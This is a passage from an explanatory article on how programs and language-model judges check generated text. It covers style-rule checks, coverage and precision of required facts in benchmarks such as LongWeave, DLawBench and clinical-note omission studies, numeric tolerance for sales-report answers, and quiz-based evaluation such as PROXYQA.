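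| By understanding the context | Capitals for a title before a name but not after it; lower case for "east" as a direction; full details at a source's first mention |
| By taste | Simple language for a general audience; smooth transitions between paragraphs; no overly complex sentences |

Some style rules are hard for a program to check because they depend on meaning. A program can easily find every numeral below 10, but under the Associated Press rules "7 apples" is wrong and "7 years old" is right. A programmer can add an exception for "years old", but the program would still flag "Maria, 7, won the race" unless it could recognise the 7 as an age. Direction words are harder, since "the East" can be the name of a region. The rubric's correction of "We went to the East last year" to "We went east last year" could therefore change what the writer meant.

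For a list of banned words, a program is usually the better choice because it applies the same test to every word, every time. It can still make mistakes, such as flagging "Mr." in a film title. A judge could recognise the title, but it might overlook a banned word elsewhere in a long article.

*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) measured how much of this checking needs a language model. It compared a 220-line program that used only text patterns and arithmetic with language models that an editorial office could run on a desktop workstation, without sending confidential manuscripts elsewhere. The program and the models all checked an invented manuscript of 2,832 words with 40 deliberate breaches of a scientific journal's instructions for authors.

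| Checker | Breaches found | False alarms on a corrected manuscript | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 31 of 40 | 0 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Best language model | 36 of 40 | 1 | 722 seconds |
| Both sets of findings combined | 40 of 40 | 1 | 722 seconds |

The model found nine breaches that the program couldn't, and the program found four that the model missed. One of those four was a 134-word caption where the limit was 100. Another was a set of tables numbered out of order, which the program detected by comparing the numbers with the order of the citations. Ozaki ran language models on the manuscript 62 times in various configurations, and no run found the numbering error.

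Of the nine breaches the program could not detect, only four required a person or a language model to interpret what a statement meant. Three others concerned layout, which software could recover from the document's formatting. One needed a lookup in a database of journal names, and one concerned which section some text belonged in.

Journal instructions are mostly formatting rules, so a program would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a news article. Ozaki's result also comes from a single manuscript with planted breaches, and the strongest models of late 2026 might miss fewer. It is still good evidence for using a program wherever a rule allows an exact test. The two checkers made different mistakes, so adding the program to the best model raised the number of breaches found from 36 to 40 and took almost no extra time.

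Breaches can also be harder to find when a judge has to look beyond a single place in the text. Ozaki classed 25 of the breaches as local, meaning that a checker could confirm each one in a single place, as with an abstract over its word limit. The other 15 involved comparing two places, judging an order or noticing an absence. One of the better models found 24 of the 25 local breaches but only 9 of the other 15. Some news rules pose the same difficulty. For example, a later reference to a study may be brief only if the first one gave full details, so a judge must check both.

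### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict suits a rule about date format, which a date either follows or doesn't. Tone is more a matter of degree, and a graded score can in principle distinguish a slight lapse from a complete failure.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, internal memos and FAQ entries. Each prompt has up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Programs give graded scores for 12 of the 21, including sentence length, keywords and lists. GPT-4o-mini gives graded scores for the other nine, including tone, precise language and evidence for claims.

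Some of the programs replace a question of taste with a calculation. To check whether sentence length varies, the program measures the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. To check readability, it uses the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which is based on the average length of sentences and words. These measures give the same result every time, but they only approximate what a reader would notice. Short sentences of common words can score well on readability even if they make no sense together.

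The judge considers one constraint at a time. Its prompt contains a description of a compliant text, such as one that keeps a single, consistent tone throughout, and asks how far the judge agrees that the passage fits it:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely disagree |
| 2 | Somewhat disagree |
| 5 | Neutral |
| 8 | Somewhat agree |
| 10 | Completely agree |

Purpura and colleagues then reduce each score to a pass or a fail, with the boundary at half the maximum. A "neutral" score of 5 therefore counts as a pass, as does an 8 or a 10, and the final results don't distinguish them.

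The same boundary applies to the programs' scores. For the rule that no sentence should exceed 25 words, the program calculates the share of sentences within the limit, so a text in which half the sentences are too long scores 0.5 and passes. All seven models passed this check more than 99% of the time, but the pass mark is too low for that to show that they kept nearly all their sentences short.

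To validate the judge, two experts labeled 250 responses as pass or fail. The judge's agreement was 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. This gives some support to the judge's pass or fail decisions. However, the experts didn't score responses from 0 to 10, so their labels can't show whether an 8 from the judge reflects better writing than a 6.

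The judge may also be lenient. Averaged over the nine constraints and seven models, it passed about 95% of responses. Purpura and colleagues don't name their measure of agreement, but if 0.82 is the share of cases where the judge and the first expert agreed, they disagreed on 18% of the sample. If the judge failed about 5% of the sample, as it did overall, then it passed at least 13% of the sample that the expert failed. Models scored above 99% on avoiding contradictions and on using positive language. Purpura and colleagues take this as a sign that models handle clear and consistent writing well, but a lenient judge could produce the same scores.

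Counting yes-or-no verdicts can also produce a graded result. If an article correctly edits 14 of 20 statements, its score of 70% has a definite meaning, and a reader can look up the six failures. A score of 7 out of 10 for tone is harder to check, but it could still help a writer compare drafts if someone had first tested whether people prefer higher-scoring drafts.

### The cost of judging

Judging style can take much longer than writing the article. Xiao and colleagues timed both steps, running one request at a time. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the texts on eight A100 GPUs, and Qwen2.5-72B judged them on another eight. The table shows the time per sample in seconds and includes the judging times for biographies and sales reports for comparison.

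| Length setting, tokens | Writing a news article | Judging a news article | Judging a biography | Judging a sales report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 87 | 9 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 22 | 120 | 2 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 33 | 156 | 20 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 33 | 1,439 | 30 | 13 |

At the longest setting, judging a news article took 24 minutes, about 44 times as long as writing it. The judge has nine times as many parameters as the writer, which makes it slower, but the same judge took only 30 seconds for a biography. News articles probably take longer mainly because the judge has to produce more text. It returns a list of true or false verdicts for a biography, but for a news article it repeats each statement, copies out the matching passage and explains its decision.

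That doesn't explain why the judging time rose ninefold between the last two settings, when the target length only doubled. The paper gives no reason, but a single unusually long response from the judge could have caused the increase. If 1,439 seconds per article were typical, judging the 200 news articles at that setting would take about 80 hours for each model. In the full experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran five judging requests in parallel and put ten news statements in each batch.

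Shorter explanations would save time but leave less for a person to audit. A program avoids that trade-off for exact rules on dates, times and banned words, because it can report the position of each error almost immediately. The judge would then copy and explain only the passages that need interpretation.

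## Checking required facts and knowledge-graph content

A required fact, such as a person's birth year, usually leaves a judge less to interpret than a style rule does. But a text can contain every required fact and still include many invented ones. Someone also has to list the required facts first, because judges often do little better than chance at noticing missing facts without a list.

### The biography task

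A knowledge graph represents people, organisations, books and other things as nodes, and records facts about them as triples. Some triples link two nodes, such as (manifesto, authored by, Cathy Allen). Others give an attribute of one node, such as (Barry Ballard, birth year, 1979). A list of triples converts easily into a checklist because each triple can become one item.

Xiao and colleagues use this property in the biography task of *LongWeave*:

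1. A script invents a main person and randomly draws a social background, a lifespan and a type, such as scientist, artist or entrepreneur.
2. The script adds other people, organisations, places, creative works and events. A table of permitted relationships sets how likely each link is, which can depend on the person's stage of life.
3. It keeps only the part of the graph closest to the main person.
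4. Fixed templates turn each relationship and attribute into a sentence. A template for birth years might produce "Barry Ballard was born in 1979."
5. The model under test receives the triples and writes a biography. The judge receives the biography and the template sentences.

The judge checks the sentences in batches of five. For each sentence, it decides whether the biography contains the core fact in any wording, ignoring style and fluency. It returns only a list of true and false verdicts, in the same order as the sentences. The coverage rate is the share of sentences marked true.

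This format makes errors hard to trace, because the judge gives no evidence for its verdicts. If the judge skips a sentence and adds an extra verdict at the end, the list has the right length but some verdicts are matched to the wrong facts.

The paper's example, the ambassador with the implausible dates, has seven triples. Suppose a model wrote this short biography from them:

> Ambassador Cathy Allen took part in the Major Promotion of 1821. She wrote *A Manifesto for Incubate Impactful E-Markets*, which appeared in 1874 and won a national prize. Her goddaughter, Ashley Bell, was born in 1961. Barry Ballard, a retail merchandiser, was born in 1978.

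| Required fact | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Allen wrote the manifesto | True |
| The manifesto appeared in 1874 | True |
| Allen took part in the Major Promotion (1821) | True |
| Ashley Bell was born in 1961 | True |
| Barry Ballard was born in 1979 | False: the biography gives 1978 |
| Ballard was a retail merchandiser | True |
| Ballard had a middle-class background | False: the biography leaves this out |

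The coverage rate is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. The wrong birth year lowers the score as much as the missing background does, so the score doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made.

The highest coverage rates were 89.3% for o3-mini and 88.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B, gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 57.9, close to the main judge's 60.7, but on news writing its score was only about half the main judge's. Judges with similar average scores can still disagree on individual facts, and Xiao and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for the biographies.

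### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of required facts that the text contains. Precision is the share of the text's claims that are true or that its source supports. The triples support five of the short biography's eight claims. They contain no prize or goddaughter, and they contradict the birth year the biography gives for Ballard. The biography's precision is therefore 5 ÷ 8, or 63%.

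Changing the biography can raise one measure while lowering the other or leaving it unchanged.

| Version of the biography | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Without the prize and the goddaughter | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| First sentence only | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| All seven facts and ten invented ones | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

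Xiao and colleagues write that the biography task penalises both missing and fabricated information. However, the judge's printed instructions cover only the presence of the required facts, and coverage is the only measure the paper lists for the task. Unless the code contains a check that the paper doesn't describe, an invented fact lowers the score only if it contradicts a required one. o3-mini's score of 89.3% therefore means that its biographies contained about 89% of the required facts. It doesn't measure whether the rest of their content was true.

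This gap matters because the task strongly encourages models to invent facts. The seven triples in the example contain 49 words, but the biography should have about 1,024. The model is supposed to use only the facts provided, so it has to fill most of the text with repetition, general remarks or inventions. None of the triples says how Ashley Bell or Barry Ballard knew the ambassador. To connect them in a smooth narrative, a model has to make up a relationship, like the goddaughter in the short biography.

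Xiao and colleagues looked for fabrication in a separate analysis of 1,400 outputs by one model, Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 labelled the failures, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They recorded 27 cases of fabricated facts and 156 of incomplete factual coverage. These counts cover all seven tasks, so they don't show how often the biographies contained fabricated facts. Several of the other tasks, such as simulating a state machine, leave little room for them.

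A precision check would be fairly easy to add. Cathy Allen doesn't exist, so the triples are the only source of facts about her, and a judge could check each claim in the biography against them. The rubric would have to specify which inferences are acceptable. For example, the triples imply that Allen was a writer, but not that critics admired her writing.

### Checking the claims in a text

FActScore (2023) made this kind of precision check popular. It splits a biography of a real person into short "atomic" facts, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The model that extracts the facts should make each one understandable on its own. Nobody can check "It appeared in 1874", for example, without knowing that "it" is the manifesto.

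Later methods changed the source of evidence and the choice of claims to check. SAFE (2024) uses search results instead of Wikipedia, so it can cover more subjects. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out material such as opinions and advice.

A text can earn perfect precision by saying very little, as the one-sentence biography does. The researchers who developed SAFE therefore combined precision with a form of recall. They set K, the number of facts a reader would want, and divide the number of supported facts by K, up to a maximum of 1:

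recall at K = min(supported facts ÷ K, 1)

With K = 7, the short biography has a recall of 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. Its precision is 0.63, so its F1 is 0.67. But this recall depends only on the number of supported facts, so any two more would raise it to 1, even if the biography still lacked Ballard's birth year and background.

Some newer methods, like *DEER*, check more than whether evidence supports each claim. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2025) also measures how many of the topic's expected aspects the claims cover. CARE, a 2026 system for medical text, flags both fabrications and omissions. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, CARE is designed to treat these as separate problems that need separate detectors.

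### Nuggets and key points

Researchers who evaluate search systems have long used lists of required facts. Participants in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call these facts "nuggets". Assessors read relevant documents, list the facts that a good answer should include and mark each as either vital or acceptable. TREC's 2024 track on answers written from retrieved documents tested a framework in which a language model can write the nuggets and judge whether an answer supports each one fully, partially or not at all.

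*Long²RAG* (2024) introduced a similar measure, key-point recall. A model extracts the main points from the retrieved documents, and a judge measures how many of them the answer includes.

Separating vital facts from the rest can change a result considerably. If the three facts about Cathy Allen are vital and the four about the other people are not, the short biography covers all the vital facts but only 71% of the facts overall. Xiao and colleagues give every triple the same weight, so Ballard's job counts as much as Allen's authorship of the manifesto.

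Both methods can miss errors outside the list. An answer that contains every nugget still gets full recall if it also invents a statistic. And if the documents used to build the list all omit an important fact, an answer gets no credit for including it.

### Coverage, accuracy and support as separate scores

A text can also mention a required fact and get it wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error from omission and fabrication. In the benchmark, a model acts as a lawyer, interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. The 461 cases come from Chinese and US court opinions. Legal experts wrote two versions of each fact, one that the client believes and one that follows the court record.

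Suppose a tenant says that she paid her whole deposit, but the court found evidence of only half. The researchers score three things:

- Fact Coverage measures whether the model has collected the fact at all. A memo that mentions the deposit gets credit even if it misreads the evidence.
- Fact Resolution measures whether the memo handles the fact correctly in light of the court record. A memo that treats full payment as proven fails.
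- Fidelity measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims. A memo that cites a receipt the tenant never mentioned loses credit.

A panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro does the judging. A judge doesn't score models from its own developer. The table shows three of the 26 models tested.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Fact Resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.934 |
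| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.741 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.710 | 0.420 | 0.898 |

Grok-4.1-Fast had the third-highest coverage of all 26 models but the fourth-lowest fidelity. Coverage alone would rank it well above DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, whose memos contained fewer of the facts but had better-supported claims. Even GPT-5.5 correctly resolved only 58% of the facts, although it covered 84%.

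Across the 26 models, fidelity had a correlation of 0.86 with information gathering, which combines Fact Coverage with a score for asking the right questions. Coverage may therefore be a reasonable way to tell which models are broadly stronger, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular memo is safe to use.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

In all these coverage checks, the judge knows which facts to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested judges without that information on notes that AI scribes draft from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The judge reads the transcript and the note, then decides whether the note has a problem. The test is important because omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes in three earlier audits.

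The researchers needed notes that were certain to be missing a known fact. They audited 98 notes by clinicians and found at least one material difference from the transcript in every one, so clinicians' notes weren't reliable enough to serve as the standard. They therefore used models to extract the facts from each transcript, audit the resulting list and correct the note against it. They tested the extraction on consultations for which human authors had already listed the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650.

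They then made flawed copies of the corrected notes, each with a single error. The main set has 293 copies with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact, based on 112 consultations. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. As a result, 150 of the omission copies contain nothing of the fact, 86 contain a fragment, and 57 still contain the full fact somewhere else.

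The main measure, paired discrimination, shows how often a judge scores the flawed copy below the correct note, with ties counting as half:

paired discrimination = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

If a judge orders 4 of 10 pairs correctly, ties 5 and reverses 1, the result is (4 + 2.5) ÷ 10 = 0.65. A judge that guesses, or gives every note the same score, gets 0.5.

The researchers first tested eight simple designs, which differ in whether the judge also considers completeness, whether it gives a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it runs once or eight times. These designs scored between 0.792 and 0.944 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.500 and 0.634 on omissions. The table compares two of the designs with three other methods.

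| Method | Omissions | Added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supports the note | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Best simple design: a score for support and completeness, from eight runs | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| G-Eval: separate scores for several broad qualities | 0.568 | 0.890 |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| Coverage of a list of about 62 facts | 0.817 | 0.665 |

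Paired discrimination is easier for the judge than the task in practice, where nobody has a perfect copy of the note for comparison. When the best simple design judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones. Designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct ones. Neither approach separated the two groups well enough to help a clinic decide which notes to check.

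All these judges used the same GPT model, without extended reasoning and with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. A Gemini model, tested with two of the designs, also scored lower on omissions (0.551 and 0.683) than on added or altered facts (above 0.95). Letting the GPT model reason at length raised one design's score from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of omissions, but its scores on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap remained.

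### Why a list of facts helps

When a note omits a fact, the judge has no text to examine, as in *AbsenceBench*. G-Eval doesn't solve this problem, because it divides the grading into several qualities but still has the judge assess each with an open question about the whole note. With a list of required facts, the judge can replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?"

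The researchers tested how much of the improvement comes from having the list and how much from judging each fact separately. They ran the test on 131 omissions that they had not used to refine prompts.

| What the judge does | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives the note one score | 0.570 |
| Gives one score, with the list of facts in its prompt | 0.634 |
| Gives one score, with the list and extended reasoning | 0.699 |
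| Gives a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

Adding the list accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about a third. Most of the rest seems to come from the separate verdicts. A judge that gives a single score can detect an omission and still give the same score, because it uses so few distinct scores. With the list in its prompt, it gave only four across 198 notes.

The one-third figure is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once, while three runs of the plain judge ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The two methods also used slightly different lists, although both had just under 40 facts on average. A longer list didn't clearly help, since the method with about 62 facts scored 0.801 on the same notes.

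The fact-by-fact method resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. The result for the 62-fact list is evidence against this, because that method used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. The researchers also selected ten notes on which a fact-by-fact judge and the best simple judge disagreed. A physician who didn't know which judge had given which verdict sided with the fact-by-fact judge every time. However, the physician was an author of the study, and the lead author works at Composo, whose production judge was among those tested.

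### High accuracy on listed facts

Judges can be very accurate when they have the question and its answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions drawn from Wikipedia articles. They asked each question alone and again within a longer request that combined five related questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the responses with reference answers. Its judgments matched a human annotator's for 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

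Chance agreement can't explain these figures. In the long answers, the models were right about 51% of the time on the first question and 30% on the fifth. If the annotated sample had a similar mix of right and wrong answers, a judge that marked everything incorrect would have agreed with the annotator about 60% of the time.

The judges in this study and the clinical study had different tasks, so the results need not conflict. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues gave their judge the facts to look for, as Xiao and colleagues did in the biography task. If a response skips a question, the judge can look for the reference answer and find that it is missing. The judges that missed omissions in clinical notes had to infer what the notes should have contained.

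The "long" answers also covered only five facts each, and the models were told to give only the information requested. A 94.8% agreement rate on such answers is good evidence for fact-by-fact checking, but little evidence of how well the judge can find one fact in a report of several thousand words. It also doesn't show how well the judge handles omissions, because the judge had no separate label for a missing answer, only correct and incorrect.

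### What a list of facts can miss

Fact lists made judges worse at finding fabrications. In the table of clinical results, the 62-fact method has the best score on omissions and the worst on added or altered facts. An invented symptom doesn't reduce the share of required facts that the note contains, which is the same weakness as in the biography task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* concludes that a coverage check needs a second judge to check whether the source supports the note.

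Repeated facts cause a different problem. In 57 notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. A three-stage version of the fact-by-fact method, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent, flagged none of these notes. That is correct if the constraint only requires the note to mention the fact, but the surviving statement was usually under a different heading, where a doctor looking in the expected place could miss it. If an allergy has to appear in the allergy section, the item must specify that section.

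Averaging the verdicts can also hide a serious omission. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers coverage by less than 3 percentage points. Correct notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. The rule about critical facts worked better than a threshold on coverage. On the main set, the rule flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones.

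A second method found more omissions with a single request that told the judge to list the facts and then check each one. With extended reasoning and a majority vote over three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. It cost about $0.05 per run, compared with $0.45 per note for the three-stage method, but it returned only a score and didn't name the missing fact.

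Both methods raised many more false alarms on notes from commercial AI scribes. The test used 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which an earlier review had found no error. The three-stage method flagged 52% of the first group and 22% of the second, while the single-request method flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed. Others probably reflect how doctors write, since a concise note can reasonably leave out some of what a patient said. The transcript alone doesn't determine which facts a note must include, so someone has to decide that before the judge can check for them.

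## Checking answers to analytical questions

A model writing a sales report has to calculate its facts from a table, so it can address every question and still get every answer wrong. The judge therefore decides separately whether the report answers each question and whether the answer is correct.

### The sales-report task

Xiao and colleagues wrote a script for *LongWeave* that generates a table of sales. Random tendencies, such as missed targets or a shortage of new customers, shift the odds for each transaction, including who makes the sale, what they sell and how much the customer pays. The script then analyses the table by representative, product, city and type of customer, and writes each result as a sentence, which becomes the reference answer to a question.

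The judge receives the report and five questions with their reference answers at a time, but not the table. For each question, the first verdict is true if the report attempts an answer. The second is true if the answer matches the reference in meaning, and it must be false if there is no answer. As with biographies, the judge gives no evidence for its verdicts.

Xiao and colleagues print the opening of one report and three of the reference answers. The table adds the correct verdicts.

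| Question | Reference answer | Report | Answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the top representative by revenue, and what did they contribute? | Chris Allen, $948,895 (31.6% of the total) | Kimberly Odonnell, $195,079.78 | Yes | No |
| What was the average deal size? | $14,993 | $7,633.91 | Yes | No |
| How many representatives met their targets? | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Yes | No |

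On these three questions, the coverage rate is 100% and the correctness rate is 0%.

The model that wrote the report may not have made a mistake, though. Its figures are consistent with one another, since $1,526,782.59 from 200 transactions averages $7,633.91. So are the reference answers, where 200 deals averaging $14,993 come to about $3.0 million and Allen's $948,895 is 31.6% of that. But the reference total is almost twice the report's, and the top sellers are different people. The printed example most likely combines a report on one table with the answers for another, although a model could also have invented a consistent set of figures. A judge that isn't given the table can't determine which happened.

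Genuine miscalculations are also common. Xiao and colleagues recorded 123 calculation failures in 1,400 outputs by Qwen3-32B. Most were in quantitative tasks like the sales report, where the model got percentages, averages or growth rates wrong.

The judge's instructions define "answered" loosely, first as attempting the specific question and then as addressing its core topic, "even briefly". A report that says "Deal sizes varied widely between cities" mentions deal size but gives no average, so it fails the first definition but arguably passes the second.

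*DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for survey articles, replaces the two verdicts with a single choice between "mentioned and correct", "mentioned but incorrect" and "not mentioned". This records the same information and prevents a judge from marking an answer as both missing and correct.

### Correct out of how many questions?

Xiao and colleagues define the coverage rate as the proportion of questions that the report answers. They describe the correctness rate only as the accuracy of the answers, which could mean the share of all questions answered correctly or the share of answered questions that are correct. *LongWeave* uses the harmonic mean of the coverage and correctness rates as the task score. If a report answers 10 of its 20 questions and gets 8 right, its coverage rate is 50%. Its correctness rate is 40% if all questions count and 80% if only answered ones do, which gives a task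 score of about 44% or 62%.

| Correctness rate taken over | Coverage rate | Correctness rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 questions | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| The 10 answered questions | 50% | 80% | 62% |

Skipping a question lowers both rates under the first method but only coverage under the second. Under the second method, a model can therefore keep its correctness rate high by answering only the easy questions.

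The ambiguity makes the published scores harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning had the highest sales score, 35.67. If the correctness rate covers all questions, the model answered between about 22% and 36% of them correctly. The lower figure applies if it attempted every question, and the higher one if it got everything it attempted right. If the correctness rate covers only answered questions, the model answered about 13% to 22% of all questions correctly. These ranges are approximate because the score is an average across reports of four target lengths.

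### How close a number must be

The judge should accept numbers that are "reasonably close" to the reference answer, but the prompt doesn't define how close. Each judge therefore applies its own limit, which may be one reason the sales scores Xiao and colleagues obtained from six judges ranged from 11.70 to 21.71.

Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *CT-FineBench*, set explicit limits for grading reports on CT scans. They use the relative error:

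relative error = |reported value − reference value| ÷ |reference value|

An error below 10% earns full credit, one from 10% to just under 30% earns half, and anything larger earns none. For a lung nodule of 12 mm, a report of 11 mm gets full credit, 10 mm gets half and 8 mm gets none. The judge first converts the values to the same unit, so "1.2 cm" is also correct.

The table applies these limits to some possible answers in a sales report. The growth rate is an invented example.

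| Report's answer | Reference answer | Relative error | Credit | Is the answer acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About $15,000" | $14,993 | 0.05% | Full | Yes, it is ordinary rounding |
| "$14,000" | $14,993 | 6.6% | Full | Probably not, since the nearest thousand is $15,000 |
| "30% of sales" | 31.6% | 5.1% | Full | Perhaps, in a brief summary |
| "9 of 20 representatives" | 10 of 20 | 10% | Half | No, a count should be exact |
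| "Growth of 1.5%" | 1.0% | 50% | None | Probably not, though it is only half a percentage point off |

Yuan and colleagues describe their limits as a heuristic that others can easily adjust. A wide margin makes sense for a nodule, because two radiologists can measure it slightly differently, but less sense for a sales table, where everyone who adds up the same column should get the same total. Apart from rounding, a difference in the total usually means the model made a mistake.

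An error of one percentage point is minor if the correct share is 50%, but it can double a growth rate of 1%. If the correct growth rate is zero, the relative error is undefined, so the rubric needs to limit the error in percentage points instead.

A judge that compares only digits would miss errors in units. "$15 thousand" and "$0.015 million" are both good approximations of $14,993, but "€14,993" is wrong even though every digit matches. The judge also has to read table headings, because "14,993" under the heading "thousands of dollars" is a thousand times too large.

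Two-part questions raise a different problem, because the judge can give only one verdict on correctness. Suppose a report correctly names Chris Allen as the top representative but gives the revenue as $848,895 instead of $948,895, about 10.5% too low. A strict judge would fail the answer, while a lenient one might pass it on the grounds that the name matters most. Splitting the question into "Who was the top representative?" and "How much revenue did they bring in?" would remove the ambiguity.

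The reference answer also gives Allen's share of total sales, which the question doesn't clearly require. A report with the right name and amount but no percentage is arguably a complete answer. The rubric should specify which parts of a reference answer are necessary and which only help the judge.

### Checking numbers with a program

A program, instead of the judge, could decide whether a number is close enough to the correct value. A language model would still find the sentence that answers the question and copy out the number and its unit. The program would then convert the unit and compare the number with the correct value, which the *LongWeave* script has already calculated.

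The program could require counts to match exactly. For amounts and percentages, it could round the reference value to the same precision as the report's number and check whether the two match. This test would accept "$15,000" for $14,993 and reject "$14,000". But it would also accept "$10,000", which is $14,993 rounded to the nearest ten thousand. Adding a maximum relative error of 2% would exclude "$10,000" while still allowing 31.6% to be rounded to 32%.

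A program always returns the same result for the same extracted number. Researchers could also change the limit and rescore every report in seconds, whereas changing a judge's prompt requires running the judge again.

Extraction is the weak point. The language model might copy the average deal size for new customers instead of the average for everyone, and the program would then reject a correct report. If the report gives 10 of 20 representatives in one place and 6 of 20 in another, the program can detect the conflict only if the model extracts both. Keeping the copied sentences would let a person check for such mistakes. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this approach, so it is unknown how much it would improve on their judge.

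### Answering questions from the text alone

A judge that has the reference answer can look for it in the text, so it may accept a passage that is too vague to inform anyone else. Given the answer "10 of 20", it might accept "about as many representatives hit their targets as missed them". A reader without the answer could not get an exact number from that sentence.

Tan and Guo (2024), in *PROXYQA*, developed a method that avoids this problem. They wanted to grade long reports on broad requests, such as one to explain how two techniques for training large AI models developed. The method has four steps:

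1. Experts decide what a good report must contain and write simple true-or-false questions about it. Each of the 100 requests has an average of 15.5 questions, which the model under test never sees.
2. The model writes its report.
3. A second model, the evaluator, reads the report and answers the questions using only the information in it. The evaluator doesn't see the correct answers.
4. The report's score is the share of questions that the evaluator answers correctly.

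The method tests whether the report gives a reader enough information to answer the question. The evaluator has to answer before its answer is compared with the correct one, so it can't read the correct answer into a vague passage. It can also combine facts from different parts of the report. If the report mentions 20 representatives in one paragraph and ten who missed their targets in another, a competent reader can work out that the other ten met theirs.

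A version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that could search the web scored highest, at 39.4%. LLaMA2-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, wrote the longest reports, averaging about 1,900 words, but scored only 4.1%. Guessing on true-or-false questions would get about half of them right, so the evaluator must usually have declined to answer when the report lacked the information.

The method requires the evaluator to answer from the report alone. Five experts checked 100 answers that GPT-4 gave as evaluator and accepted 91. They counted an answer as an error if GPT-4 had misread the report or used outside knowledge. Outside knowledge would be less of a risk with *LongWeave*, because no model could have learned the sales figures of an invented company beforehand.

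Like a list of required facts, the questions can't reveal invented claims that they don't cover, as Tan and Guo acknowledge. Errors are also harder to trace than with direct matching, because a wrong answer could come from a flaw in the report or a mistake by the evaluator.

Later benchmarks, such as *CT-FineBench*, have adapted the method. Yuan and colleagues turned features of each finding, such as its location and size, into 44,268 questions with answers from real CT reports. Four annotators, who could consult language models for medical knowledge, had first reviewed the list of features. The evaluator extracts each answer from the generated report, or returns a null value if the report doesn't contain it. Missing and wrong answers both score zero, so the final score doesn't distinguish omissions from errors. Yuan and colleagues report that their scores matched expert assessments better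 than earlier measures did and were much more sensitive to small factual errors.

*SurveyBench* (2025) uses quizzes to grade academic survey articles. A search step selects the paragraphs most similar to each quiz question, and a model then answers from those paragraphs and cites its evidence. If a judge finds the evidence insufficient, the answer scores zero, even if it sounds plausible. This discourages the use of outside knowledge. But if the search misses the right paragraph, the survey loses credit for information it contains.

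*DynamicBench* (2025) draws questions and answers from the generated report itself and checks them against web searches and a database of financial reports. This can catch a false figure that no prewritten question covers, but not an omission, so the benchmark grades completeness separately.

### Questions without a single right answer

A script can calculate the answers to all the questions printed for the sales task. A manager would also want to know why sales fell and what to do about it. The script planted certain tendencies in the data, so it could check whether a report mentions them, for example that one representative did unusually badly. But nobody could tell from the table whether that person was ill, had a difficult territory or was bad at selling.

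Even a question about numbers can have several right answers. Suppose a company's sales fell from $4 million in March (250 deals averaging $16,000) to $3 million in April (200 deals averaging $15,000). Valuing the 50 lost deals at March's average attributes $800,000 of the fall to having fewer deals, while using April's average attributes $750,000. Both methods are sound, but a judge with only the first figure as its reference answer might reject the second.

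*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 open-ended business questions about real-world databases and uses a rubric that allows for different valid approaches. Experts divide each question into smaller requirements and list the valid ways of meeting each one, called paths. Each path has its own rubric items. On average, a question has about six of the smallest requirements, 13 paths and 22 items.

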